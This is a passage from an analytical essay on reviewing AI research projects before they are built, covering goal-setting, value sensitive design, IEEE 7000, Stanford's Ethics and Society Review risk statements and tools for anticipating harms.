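All four teams judged the same two ideas to be high in risk and low in benefit: a system to evaluate teachers, and one to monitor students' faces and posture for signs of cheating in exams. They generally liked the ideas for a careers adviser and a programming assistant. Teams agreed quickly about risks but argued much longer about benefits, often asking "but benefits for whom?" An essay marker, for instance, would save teachers time, but teachers would not pay for it.

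The agreement is encouraging but partly reflects the choice of ideas. The researchers chose ideas with a range of risks, drawing on a database of AI incidents for the dangerous ones, so the worst ideas may have been easy to spot. Nobody's job or budget depended on the answer. The study also did not follow any real project to see whether the favoured ideas succeeded.

Still, a panel could borrow the study's one-page card, which participants found unexpectedly useful and some wanted for their own organisations. It could also borrow the practice of comparing several ideas at once. The researchers had teams do this because earlier studies had found that people rate a design more generously when they see it alone. A panel normally sees one proposal at a time, so it could ask the team to bring its second-best formulation as well.

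Kim and colleagues tried their assurance method on two real systems. They interviewed four people who had worked on a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, and seven involved in a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They also showed the method to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance.

The document tool was meant to help employees with their daily work, but the developers had not consulted them enough at the start. One of its designers described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Managers had pushed for the tool because the business wanted to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Employees received it poorly in testing, and the company never deployed it.

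The housing system, which was still in testing, had a problem similar to one in Wisconsin's schools. One of its users wanted concrete information about what the model did for people downstream but had no way to get it.

Kim and colleagues conclude that an assessment at the start would have made the document tool's failure cheaper. That is plausible, but they already knew the tool had failed when they assessed it. They had also used the interviews about this tool to design their rating scheme, so it is unsurprising that the scheme picked up the tool's faults. They describe their evidence as exploratory and make no causal claims. Most of the experts thought the method was sound, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to be assessed by outsiders.

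### Why organisations drop AI systems

Early questions save effort only if they catch the problems that end projects. Chappidi and Singh looked for those problems in two places.

The researchers first searched the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies, for cases in which an organisation had decided not to build a system or had stopped building or using it. They found 91 such cases among 2,109 entries. Organisations had abandoned 77 of the 91 systems (85%) after deployment, and ethical concerns contributed to the decision in 81 of the 91 cases.

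They then surveyed practitioners recruited through professional networks. Twenty-eight people with relevant roles described 12 projects that their organisations had dropped and 5 that had continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. Technical and organisational problems, such as poor data, weak model performance and changing priorities, were the most common in these 17 cases, and only 3 cases involved ethical concerns.

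| | Public incidents | Practitioners' cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 91 | 17 |
| Involved ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Outcome | All abandoned, 77 of them after deployment | 12 abandoned, 5 continued |

The two sources differ mostly because they cover different kinds of projects. A database of controversies collects systems that have upset someone, usually ones already in use, so it rarely includes a project that a company quietly dropped because the data were bad. The survey does include such projects, but 17 cases from volunteers are far too few to show how common each reason is. Chappidi and Singh also found that practitioners were more willing to describe projects that went ahead than ones that ended. Neither source can be used to estimate what share of all AI projects fail because of ethics.

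An organisation's stated reason for a decision may not be the whole reason. Critics complained that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, spread misinformation, but a spokesperson explaining why the university took it offline mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

The survey's main lesson for a review panel is that a form asking only about ethics could miss many of the problems that end projects. Four of the 12 abandoned projects had undefined success criteria, which the fifth question in the table would have exposed. Most respondents said their organisations had no particular process for deciding whether to go ahead.

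### Whether the check ends weak projects sooner

The survey gives some support for checking goals early to save effort. Of the 12 abandoned projects, 6 ended during problem formulation or data collection, and the other 6 ended only after the team had a model to evaluate, retrain or deploy. The later group included three of the four projects with undefined success criteria, a problem that somebody could have noticed before those teams trained anything.

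One team that wanted to identify high-risk labour operations stopped work while still formulating the problem, partly because it could not measure its target. Another team had the same difficulty with an algorithm for predicting criminality but dropped the system only after developing it.

But stopping a project early is not always right. A strict panel might have ended the labour project when it only needed better data. The respondent from that project thought that news reports or a list of vessels involved in illegal fishing could have served as a proxy, and would reconsider the project in partnership with front-line organisations.

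The time saved also depends on how often the check catches weak projects. Suppose it takes three working days per project, one project in five is weak, and stopping a weak project early saves 40 days. If the check catches half of the weak projects, it saves an average of four days per project, one more than it takes. If it catches only a quarter, it saves two days, one fewer than it takes, even before counting any good projects it stops by mistake. Nobody has measured these quantities. Jung and colleagues cite estimates that about 85% of AI initiatives fail, which would make weak projects common, but many of those failures may have causes that no early question could reveal.

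Somebody then has to act on the answers. In one of the five projects that continued, the respondent had warned that the system might make things up, but the client wanted a solution that used AI. Participants in Jung and colleagues' workshops said that board members or investors often overrode decisions in favour of ambitious, risky ideas. People in such organisations may already know that a project is weak, and a panel that controls money or data could make their concerns harder to ignore.

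The check will probably save effort when a project is expensive, its goal is practical and a small test could show that the target is wrong. For a two-week experiment, it may be quicker to build the system and see whether it meets the goal.

### When researchers cannot state their goals yet

Observations of data science teams at work give the strongest reason to doubt early goal-setting. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate team and followed its work, including a project on special financing for car loans. They found that the team's formulation of a problem was always open to negotiation and changed as the work went on. The available data and methods shaped the question as much as the original objective did. In CRISP-DM, the main process guide for data mining, teams are also meant to move back and forth between stages.

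Practitioners in Jung and colleagues' trial said they usually build a basic product, gather feedback and change direction. In Kim and colleagues' trial, several interviewees said that real projects blend stages or return to earlier ones.

A panel that insists on a final target before anyone has looked at the data may cause the misfit it wants to prevent. The team will choose whatever is easiest to measure, and then feel bound by it because the panel approved it. Setting a target is also difficult for basic research, because its results may matter most for purposes nobody had in mind.

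There is still reason to keep checking whether the planned system fits the project's goals. Passi and Barocas found that people rarely considered ethical questions explicitly as they formulated the problem. If the target changes without anyone noticing, the project can end up far from its purpose, and approval of the old target then means little.

Exploratory researchers can usually say what they want to find out, even if they cannot name a target variable. A team looking for patterns in old school records could write that it wants to learn whether first-year attendance helps predict later difficulties, and that it will stop after three months if it finds nothing beyond what grades already show. The team does not need to name a product or a user yet, and a clear negative result counts as success.

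Under the triage suggested earlier, such a team would already have to come back if it decided to build a product. The panel need only ask it to report when it settles on a target as well, and should let it change the target freely until then. This is a small request, requiring only a short paragraph and a date for a second review, but none of these studies examined basic research, so nobody knows whether it would discourage people with unusual ideas.

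## Finding the affected people and turning their values into requirements

A system can reach its goal and still harm people. An AI tutor might help more students finish a course while schools use it to employ fewer teachers. Once a panel knows what a project is for, it needs to ask whom the system will affect, what matters to them and what the team will build differently as a result.

The best-known method for answering these questions is value sensitive design (VSD), which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed in the field of human-computer interaction. VSD defines values as "what is important to people in their lives", with a focus on ethics. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) warns that something can be important to people without being morally valuable. For example, some people think it is important to treat others differently because of their race, and a design team has no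 reason to help them do so.

Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, divide the work into three investigations:

- **Conceptual:** the team works out whom the system could affect, which values are at stake and where those values might conflict.
- **Empirical:** the team asks or observes these people to learn what they value, what they mean by it and what matters most to them.
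- **Technical:** the team examines how existing designs support or undermine those values, and looks for designs that would do better.

Umbrello and Van de Poel (2021) write in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that a team can carry out these investigations in any order or at the same time. In the tutoring project, for example, a team might first assume that teachers want control over their lessons. Interviews might show that teachers would gladly hand over marking but not explaining. The team would then check whether its software lets a teacher take over an explanation.

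### Listing the people affected

VSD covers direct stakeholders and also indirect ones, whom teams tend to forget because they never appear in a user test. The method's developers also look for people whom a design excludes, according to their page *About VSD*. They have made a set of tokens that a team can lay out to show how the groups relate.

A team without tokens can ask a few plain questions. The answers below are examples for an AI tutor and do not come from the Stanford team.

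| Question | People the tutor could affect |
|---|---|
| Who uses it? | Students and teachers |
| Whose data does it learn from? | Students on earlier courses, who may never use it |
| Whose work could it change? | Teachers, teaching assistants and private tutors |
| Who deals with the results? | Parents, and the teachers who take the class next year |
| Who gets left out? | Students without a suitable device, and those who have already dropped out |

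Stanford's Ethics and Society Review asks applicants to consider society as a whole, groups within it and the rest of the world. One team planning to analyse satellite images for sustainability projects recognised that its models might work less well in some parts of the world. It promised to test them globally, especially in Africa, because similar models had concentrated on America.

Researchers and reviewers notice different people. Bernstein and colleagues compared the statements that researchers wrote for 35 small grants with the review panel's comments. The researchers most often worried about whether their data, participants or intended users were representative (18 proposals). The panel most often raised harm to particular groups (11 proposals), which only 7 of the researchers' statements had mentioned. The panel may have focused less on representation because the researchers had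 already covered it, but the comparison still suggests that a team can think carefully about its data and overlook the people its results affect.

Panels can also be wrong about who is affected. One panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researcher replied that communities close to an ice sheet do not see larger changes in sea level, and the panel accepted this. Only academics took part, so nobody asked the communities whether they wanted the findings.

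The first list of affected people is usually too long for a team to consult everyone on it. The team should prioritize people who could suffer serious harm and cannot easily avoid it, and write down why it left others out. Otherwise, it may consult whoever is easiest to reach.

### From a value to a test

A value such as fairness is too general for an engineer to build from. Van de Poel's value hierarchy adds two levels below the value. A norm states what respecting the value means in a particular setting, and a design requirement states what the system must do to follow the norm.

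The table applies the hierarchy to the three questions that Stanford's panel asked the tutoring team. The commitments come from Bernstein and colleagues. The values, norms and requirements are illustrative examples.

| | Teachers' jobs | Representation in the data | Engagement target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | Teachers' livelihoods | Fairness between groups of learners | Fairness to struggling students |
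| **Norm** | The tutor should help teachers, not replace them. | The tutor should work for learners of every background. | The tutor should not neglect students who are likely to drop out. |
| **Testable requirement** | A lesson starts only after a teacher signs in, and the teacher can change or stop any activity. | In every group named in advance, the average learning gain is at least 90% of the overall average. | Students at high risk of dropping out are at least as likely to finish as similar students without the tutor. |
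| **Researchers' commitment** | Design the tutor on the assumption that a teacher is in the room with the student. | Put a specialist in inclusive education in charge of this work, and test the tutor with diverse groups. | Make the problem one of the project's research questions, and consult experts on educational equity throughout. |

None of the commitments includes a pass mark. The promise to consult experts is the hardest to check, because the team could hold every meeting without changing anything. A panel could approve the project on these terms, as Stanford's did, and ask for the missing pass marks before the first trial in a school.

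**Teachers' jobs.** A school could meet the requirement in the table and still cut jobs, by having one teacher sign in for three classes and dismissing the other two teachers. The research team can't control a school's staffing, but it can record and publish the number of students per teacher during trials.

The team also cited research that put teachers among the workers least likely to lose their jobs to AI. This evidence was reasonable, but it concerned the whole occupation rather than this product, and AI tutors in 2026 can do far more than those of 2021.

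Germany's Corona Datenspende, a 2020 app that collected health data to track Covid-19, raised a similar problem. The government said the app would be voluntary, but scholars pointed out that an employer or a transport company might require people to use it. Umbrello and Van de Poel conclude that a team cannot reliably predict such behaviour from the design alone. They recommend starting with very small trials and gradually expanding them, much as researchers do with new drugs.

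**Representation in the data.** "Diverse groups" is too vague to test, so the team has to name the groups in advance and recruit enough people from each. The panel was right to ask how the team would recruit them. In a trial of 1,000 students, a group that makes up 2% has only 20 students. If half of them pass, the margin of error on their pass rate is about 22 percentage points either way, so the trial could miss a serious problem.

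**The engagement target**

Suppose a course has 80 students who are likely to finish and 20 who are struggling, and the team has two versions of the tutor.

| | Likely to finish (80) | Struggling (20) | Total who finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Version A | 78 | 6 | 84 |
| Version B | 73 | 10 | 83 |

A team that looks only at the total will choose version A, even though fewer struggling students finish with it than with no tutor. The requirement in the earlier table rules out version A.

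Umbrello and Van de Poel distinguish values a system should promote from values it must respect. Teams usually turn the first into targets to meet as fully as possible and the second into limits the design may not cross. Here the team would raise the total as far as it could without letting the result for struggling students fall below 8.

The limit depends on what the team means by fairness. If fairness means that no group ends up worse off, version B passes. If it means equal completion rates, both versions fail. With version B, 91% of one group finish, but only 50% of the other do.

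Van de Poel shows the same thing with privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, users need a way to choose who sees their data and change that choice later. If it means sharing information only where people would find it appropriate, the app may send medical data to a doctor but not to an employer. A panel should therefore agree on what a value means before it argues about a number.

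IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* describes turning values into requirements as translation, not deduction, so two sensible teams may end up with different requirements from the same values. A panel can check the translation by asking what each requirement is for. If a team requires students to log in every day and can't say how this helps them learn, it should probably drop the requirement.

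### When values conflict

The tutoring team's promise about teachers could conflict with access to education. In its original statement, the team planned to offer fully autonomous teaching only "where there is no human option". Requiring a teacher to always be in the room would shut out a student whose school can't find a mathematics teacher.

Van de Poel describes four ways to handle a conflict between values. The applications to the tutor are illustrations.

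- **Optimise:** put both values on a common scale and choose the design with the best total. This would mean deciding how much schooling is worth one teacher's job, which few people would agree on.
- **Set minimums:** accept any design that is good enough on each value. The tutor could teach alone only in schools that have advertised for a teacher and failed to find one.
- **Respecify:** look for another reasonable version of a norm. A teacher could be responsible for the lesson without being in the room.
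- **Innovate:** find a design that avoids the conflict. The team might build a version that helps a local adult with little mathematics lead the class.

I would start with respecification, because it takes only a conversation and may show that the conflict came from the wording. Setting minimums is a good second choice, but someone then has to justify the numbers.

When the conflict is between people, VSD has a method called value dams and flows, in which the team includes features that most people want (flows) and avoids features that some people strongly oppose (dams). The method protects a minority that would be outvoted. It can also give a veto to a well-organised group, such as teachers who oppose every form of autonomous tutoring, at the expense of students who have no teacher.

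People can also agree on a requirement for different reasons. Teachers may want to control the tutor to protect their jobs, while parents may want teachers to control it so that an adult is in charge of their children. A panel doesn't need to settle which reason is better if both groups accept the same design.

### Turning the steps into an engineering process

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, approved a standard called IEEE 7000 in June 2021. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC then adopted it, and it appeared in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Its process runs roughly as follows:

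1. The organisation describes what the system is for, where people will use it and who has a stake in it.
2. It asks stakeholders about their values, ranks the values and records them in a register.
3. It turns the most important values into requirements and checks these with stakeholders.
4. It designs the system around the risk of breaking those requirements.

The main addition to VSD is traceability, the ability to follow a value from the first conversation to a feature of the finished design. Suppose a programmer wants to remove the tutor's sign-in step because it annoys people. The record shows that the step exists to protect teachers' control of the lesson, so the programmer knows what to replace and whom to ask. A small research team could do this in a spreadsheet with one row per requirement.

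The standard is voluntary, and organisations of any size can use it. It describes how to arrive at a fairness requirement but, as ISO/IEC/IEEE acknowledge, gives no specific guidance on designing an algorithm to meet it, so a team still needs a specialist for the design.

IEEE 7000 is one of at least seven published processes for designing AI systems with people's needs or values in mind. Most cover planning in far more detail than the later stages. Microsoft's HAX workbook and a process from the consultancy PwC start from fixed principles and include no explicit instruction to ask stakeholders for others. Only two of the seven, Umbrello and Van de Poel's process and value-sensitive algorithm design, include building a prototype and checking it against stakeholders' values. In value-sensitive algorithm design, the team tries out several algorithms with the community and refines them in response.

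This imbalance matters to a review panel because a team can follow a respectable process and produce a good list of values, yet have no way to find out whether the system is consistent with them. The panel should ask how and when the team will test each requirement.

### Ways to learn what people value

A team can start from a published list of values, such as Friedman and colleagues' list of 13, which includes privacy, autonomy, freedom from bias and environmental sustainability. A list is quick to use and helps the team remember common problems, but it can omit whatever is unusual about a project. Asking the affected people can fill that gap, though they may be unable to put an important value into words, and the team may not invite the right people. Umbrello and Van de Poel recommend using both methods for AI.

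There are several ways to ask. The costs and times below are rough estimates for a project like the tutor, not measurements.

| Method | Cost | Speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | One or two hours of staff time per person, plus analysis | Two to four weeks for a dozen people | Disagreements that appear only when groups meet |
| Workshops | Several hours per participant, payment and a facilitator | Three to six weeks, mostly to find people and a date | People who cannot attend or will not speak in front of others |
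| Representatives on the panel | High to recruit and train, then low per project | Days, once they are in place | Anyone whose life differs from the representative's |
| Existing research | A few hours or days of reading | Days | New effects, local conditions and people whom nobody has studied |

For a light review, existing research and two or three phone calls are probably enough. For a full review of the tutor, I would interview teachers and students separately and then bring them together to discuss the conflicts. A teacher may not admit to fearing for their job in front of the head teacher who decides on staffing. The team should also look for students who dropped out, since a workshop held in a school will miss them.

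For *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) ran four online workshops of two and a half hours with 17 early-career AI researchers, all but one of them students. They gave each participant a £25 gift card. In total, the workshops cost £425 in gift cards and took about 43 hours of participants' time, not counting preparation or analysis.

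The researchers wanted to know whether toolkits for responsible AI help their users think about values. From 63 toolkits, they chose two sets of prompt cards, one from Nokia and one from MIT. Participants first matched 20 Nokia cards to the 13 values from VSD. They agreed with the researchers on 17 cards. On the other three, the researchers had chosen accountability, while the participants chose informed consent, universal usability and human welfare. Participants also struggled with "calmness" and "courtesy", which some saw as by-products rather than main concerns.

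The participants then imagined they were building a chatbot to help people manage their health, and listed what the team should do to make it responsible. About half started with the Nokia cards and the others with the MIT cards.

| | Ideas with Nokia cards | Ideas with MIT cards |
|---|---|---|
| Nokia cards first | 84 | 35 |
| MIT cards first | 69 | 42 |
| Total | 153 | 77 |
| Number of cards | 20 | 7 |
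| Ideas per card | 7.7 | 11 |

Participants came up with about twice as many ideas with the Nokia cards as with the MIT cards, but there were nearly three times as many Nokia cards, and two of the four researchers worked for Nokia Bell Labs. The participants' comments are more useful than the totals. They liked the open questions on the Nokia cards for group discussion and the examples on the MIT cards for learning. One complained that the Nokia cards did nothing about legal questions except "highlighting my ignorance". Another noticed that the Nokia toolkit would report progress whatever a user typed into it.

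A panel that writes its own form should therefore combine open questions with worked examples and have a person read the answers. These workshops showed how young researchers think about other people's values, but no patients took part, so the workshops couldn't test whether the researchers guessed those values correctly. So a toolkit can prepare a team for a conversation with stakeholders but can't replace it.

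### Whose values count

Some critics complain that VSD collects values without saying which should prevail, and others object that it assumes too many universal values. Van de Poel replies that designers have to work with moral disagreement and uncertainty, so the method should not commit to a single moral theory. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) gives this some support, finding that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology.

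This explains why VSD offers no ranking, but a panel still has to decide. If it may set aside a value for not being a moral one, as Van de Poel allows, the panel's own views matter a great deal. At Stanford, the reviewers were all faculty, so professors were deciding what would be fair to schoolteachers. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a respected group from across the university lends the decision legitimacy, but they call the absence of community stakeholders an obvious limitation. A panel can make its power easier to challenge by recording whom the team consulted, which objections it overruled and why.

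Some people would also count the AI systems used in experiments as stakeholders. This would matter if those systems can be harmed, which is disputed.

A team may consult people only to show that it has done so. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise can suit the most powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised people or future generations. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, add that people with little influence are less likely to be invited while the design can still change.

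They point to Turkopticon as a better example. Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small tasks for pay, without a guaranteed minimum wage. Turkopticon adds workers' reviews to the site to help other workers decide whether to accept a task. Its designers involved workers in the design and later asked them what they thought of the public story about the tool. But Turkopticon came after the harm had begun, and it helped workers cope with the site without giving them a say in how Amazon ran it.

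Traceability gives a panel a simple way to check for tokenism, because the team can list what stakeholders asked for and what the team changed in response. A team may have good reasons to refuse a request, but if 20 conversations led to no changes, the panel should ask what purpose they served.

A team doing basic research, such as studying a new learning method, may not know who will eventually use its work. Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design* suggests that VSD can begin with a technology instead of a group of users, but the team would then have to imagine the stakeholders, and a panel that insists on a full list will get guesses. It is better for the panel to accept "we don't know yet" and ask only about people the project already affects, such as those in its data. The team can make a full list when somebody proposes an application.

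That application may not have a clear beginning. Pozzi and Tacq describe software that predicts which patients will misuse opioids. It grew out of simpler patient-record systems, so a team never had a single moment to build the right values in. They favour regularly checking whether a system still serves the values it should. For a review panel, this means treating a new use of an old system as a new project.

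An AI system may stop meeting its requirements as it learns. Umbrello and Van de Poel imagine a tax office that trains a model to pick out returns for extra checks. The office removes ethnicity from the data, and then postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The model may still learn a biased rule from the remaining data, and staff may not be able to find it by inspecting the model.

Umbrello and Van de Poel recommend training such a model for fairness as well as for catching fraud, releasing it in small steps, and monitoring and redesigning it for as long as people use it. This is sound advice, but a research grant may end long before people stop using the system, so the panel should ask who will run the tests after the grant ends. If the tutor changes only when its developers release a new version, they can repeat the tests before each release. If it learns continuously from students, somebody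 has to test it on a schedule and have the authority to switch it off.

A system that stays the same can still fall short when people's values change or become clearer. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, made people feel their privacy was threatened even when it was not recording, so a requirement to store data safely would not have addressed this concern.

VSD also has a more basic weakness. In 2024, Van de Poel found few good examples of teams that had handled several values throughout a design and then systematically evaluated the result. Nor was there a good method for confirming that a design embodied the values its makers intended. A panel can reasonably use VSD to find neglected people and ask for testable promises, but it should not treat a completed VSD exercise as evidence that the system will be fair.

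## Predicting the effects of a system that does not exist yet

A team has to forecast what an unbuilt system will do itself, because stakeholders can tell it what matters to them but not what the system's effects will be. Applicants to Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) submit a written forecast, usually about a page long, with their grant proposal.

### Writing a risk statement

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) awards the grants. The form it gave applicants in the first year, Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020* (2020), has two parts. In the first part, researchers describe the most important risks to:

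- **society**, meaning the whole society that the research is meant for
- **groups within it**, because marginalised people may bear more of the risk
- **the wider world**, including countries the researchers did not have in mind but where somebody could abuse the results.

In the second part, the researchers state a principle that everyone in their field should follow to reduce these risks, then turn it into design decisions for their own project. They should also consider what could happen when others build on their work. The form gives the example of a healthcare algorithm that may be biased against Black patients. The principle is that researchers should audit all such algorithms for under-represented groups, and the team's design decision is how to collect the data for its own audit.

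Bernstein and colleagues added the second part because researchers in early rounds named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, which made a project look safer without changing it.

A team can still fill in both parts and promise very little. One team, working on sensing stress at work, recognised that oppressive employers and repressive governments could use the technology to monitor people, but said only that it would take privacy and users' control seriously. The panel asked for specific features. The team's reply covered data protection, but not what it could do early on about the risks that would arise once a company sold the product. The panel finally accepted the team's promise to explain its privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project.

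The weak entry below is based on that first statement. The strong one is an illustration.

| | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | Employers could misuse the sensor. | An employer could make staff wear the sensor and dismiss those who seem stressed. Staff who need the job could not refuse. |
| **Principle** | Researchers should take privacy seriously. | The person wearing a sensor should control its readings. |
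| **Design decision** | The team will respect users' privacy. | The software analyses readings on the wearer's own device and cannot send them to an employer. Before the first workplace trial, an outside security specialist will try to extract them. |

A panel can check the strong entry by looking at the software and asking for the specialist's results. But even this design would not stop a company from building its own version that reports to managers. The promise to explain the privacy features in papers might help discourage this, but only if the company cares what the researchers think.

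A fair rule would let a team call a risk unlikely if it explains how it knows. The team that planned to analyse satellite images argued that authoritarian governments could already collect the data they needed for surveillance, so its models would add little. If that is true, the team should focus on other risks. The panel replied that the argument assumed such governments would find other data more attractive, and suggested gathering evidence on how people in each area are watched now.

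A project's promised benefits are forecasts too. In *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*, Jackson and Scott (2026) criticize researchers for justifying harmful technology with benefits that may never arrive. Their main example is robotics research "for search and rescue" that covers only the search and could equally help police or soldiers track people. They do not measure how common this is, but a panel could reasonably ask who has said they would use the robot for rescues.

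Researchers also write about the wrong risks. In the first year, 14 of 35 statements for small grants raised matters that an institutional review board (IRB) should handle, such as consent from participants. Stanford's later form, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, tells applicants to omit these matters and imagine that a company has commercialised the research or a government has based a policy on it. It also recommends a separate principle and commitment for each risk, which makes it harder to leave a risk unaddressed.

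A team that doesn't know where to begin can use the three cases in the NeurIPS conference's checklist for authors, which Jackson and Scott quote: the system works correctly, it gives wrong results, or somebody misuses it. With a stress sensor, an anxious employee could miss a promotion because the readings are accurate, a calm employee could miss one because they are wrong, and a manager could use the sensor, accurate or not, to find out who is easiest to intimidate.

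### What teams and panels notice

For 26 of the 35 small-grant proposals in the ESR's first year, panels raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. These included 18 of the 25 proposals that panels passed without asking for a response, so even acceptable statements usually left out risks.

The panels were less good at suggesting what to do. They offered specific ways to reduce a risk on 6 proposals, pointed to earlier work on 4 and suggested a collaborator on 2. The training in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) is designed to address the same difficulty. In a three-hour session, small groups pick the most serious issues in a realistic case, link them to general requirements such as fairness, and choose practical measures from a prepared list. If they have time, they look for measures that conflict. For instance, audit logs make a system more accountable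 but can threaten privacy. A panel could keep a similar list and add to it after each round.

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported how often each risk came up in HAI projects.

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsened inequality | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
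| Errors by the tool or model | 34% |
| Leaving out affected communities | 26% |
| Mistakes by users | 23% |

The ESR team produced these figures by recording the risks mentioned in each proposal and in the panel's comments. The figures therefore measure which risks researchers and reviewers noticed. Nobody checked whether 80% of the finished systems were biased. The table leaves out any risk that nobody thought of, however much harm it later did, and it counts a passing worry the same as a serious one.

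The form may also have affected the figures. After about 70 proposals, the ESR began giving applicants a table of common risks, including unrepresentative data, misuse and harm to particular groups. People are more likely to mention a risk they have just read about.

The risks people identify can differ a good deal from the problems that occur. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared developers' published descriptions of their models on the sharing site Hugging Face with a collection of risks from the research literature and a public database of AI incidents. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, and researchers about effects on society. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents, but developers and researchers both gave them too little attention.

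Stanford's applicants and reviewers did notice misuse in most projects. But the incident database is also an incomplete record of harm because it depends on media reports, which cover fraud with a faked voice but may miss a slow decline in teaching jobs. Developers had often barely tried to describe risks. About 85% of the 64,116 descriptions with a risk section had nothing substantial in it, mostly because the developer hadn't filled in the template.

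### When a team needs outside help

One Stanford team wanted to build software that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. The examples on the ESR form helped the researchers see that somebody could use the software to find dangerous chemicals rather than avoid them. They promised to publicise the proper uses and monitor how people used the tool. The panel thought the tool would attract malicious users and encouraged the team to do more.

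The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. Stanford HAI's letter cites an article on the subject, Shankar and Zare's *The Perils of Machine Learning in Designing New Chemicals and Materials* (2022). The team then voluntarily went back to the ESR for advice, and the ESR began work on guidance for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

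A group from Stanford and other institutions published that guidance in November 2024. Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) summarises the advice as restricting access to models where necessary, auditing the data, making the models easier to understand, and having a way to stop work whose risks outweigh its benefits. David Magnus, one of the ESR's founders, said researchers had been asking how to prevent misuse "but had no idea of what to do"; the ESR can now offer later teams this advice.

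This forecast changed what people did, but the review was only partly responsible. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 account, the two chemists wrote their article in response to a paper that had demonstrated the danger with drug-discovery software. No one knows whether the guidance has prevented any misuse. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that there are still no binding rules or standard frameworks for the misuse of biological AI models. It cites an analysis that found safeguards in fewer than 1.5% of more than 1,100 such models.

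### Unforeseeable or only unconsidered

Sceptics regard risk statements as guesswork because of the Collingridge dilemma, and AI safety researchers partly agree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the downstream effects of AI as so diffuse and systemic that they are hard to characterise with much confidence.

But sometimes a team fails to foresee an effect because it never looked. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about "unanticipated consequences". Most researchers now say "unintended consequences", which can also include effects that somebody expected. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) cites critics who think the newer term lets people avoid responsibility for effects they could easily have foreseen.

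Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists from 10 North American universities, 9 of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 thought that researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen some result from their own work. Yet none tried to anticipate them unless a grant application, an IRB or a conference required it. They had no method for doing so and felt pressure to publish quickly. Some thought that the IRB dealt with the matter, that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that nobody would use their work anyway.

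One research team released a demonstration of a language system, expecting few people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. Although the team could hardly have predicted such popularity, it could have expected some people to try to break the system. Another researcher changed topic after people on Reddit, a discussion site, pointed out a problem with a project they had seen in a video. A reviewer might have noticed the same problem in a proposal.

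Twenty interviews cannot establish how often this happens. But the ESR panels raised risks that 26 proposals had not mentioned, which suggests that it is common if the panels' worries were reasonable. One explanation, from *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023), is that AI failures recur largely because practitioners don't know about earlier cases. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) conjectures that the cause is a lack of imagination.

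Hindsight can make an effect look more predictable than it was. Jackson and Scott point out that the paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an early method for making realistic images, did not mention social impacts, although people already worried about faked pictures. A panel could have named that risk at the time, but it could hardly have known that this method would work so much better than others, or how soon anyone with a computer could make fake pornography of a classmate.

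The objection is therefore stronger for some effects than for others:

| Kind of effect | Example | What the panel can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| It has happened with similar systems | A model works badly for people missing from its data | A search for past cases, and a test |
| It follows from the plan | A tutor rewarded for engagement neglects likely dropouts | A change to the design |
| It depends on what other people choose to do | An employer uses a stress sensor to decide whom to dismiss | Limits on access or features |
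| Nobody has a reason to expect it | None that a team could list | Small steps, monitoring and a way to stop |

Teams can find the first two kinds if they look. For the third, they can say it might happen but not how likely it is. The sceptics are right about the fourth, and a panel that demands a longer list of risks will only get more guesses.

Requiring researchers to write an impact statement doesn't guarantee that they think much about the impact. In 2020 NeurIPS required a broader impact statement with every paper. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of 300 and found that they covered subjects such as bias, privacy, labour and the environment, and varied in how specific and how certain they were. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covered all 1,898 statements and compared fields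 and institutions. Neither study compared the expected effects with what happened afterwards. NeurIPS has since replaced the statement with its checklist. Some of Do and colleagues' interviewees called such statements superficial, and one said that researchers think about the consequences while writing up a study instead of while designing it.

### Using AI to find missed effects

Several tools now help teams think of harms. *RiskLens* (2026) describes one that uses a language model to write examples of how a failure could affect different people, and another that collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. Farsight shows developers reports of past incidents related to the application they are building. In tests with 14 people per comparison, *Farsight* (2024) found that users named more harms with the tool than with a written guide, which would give a panel more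 to read, but the harms were not significantly more likely or more severe.

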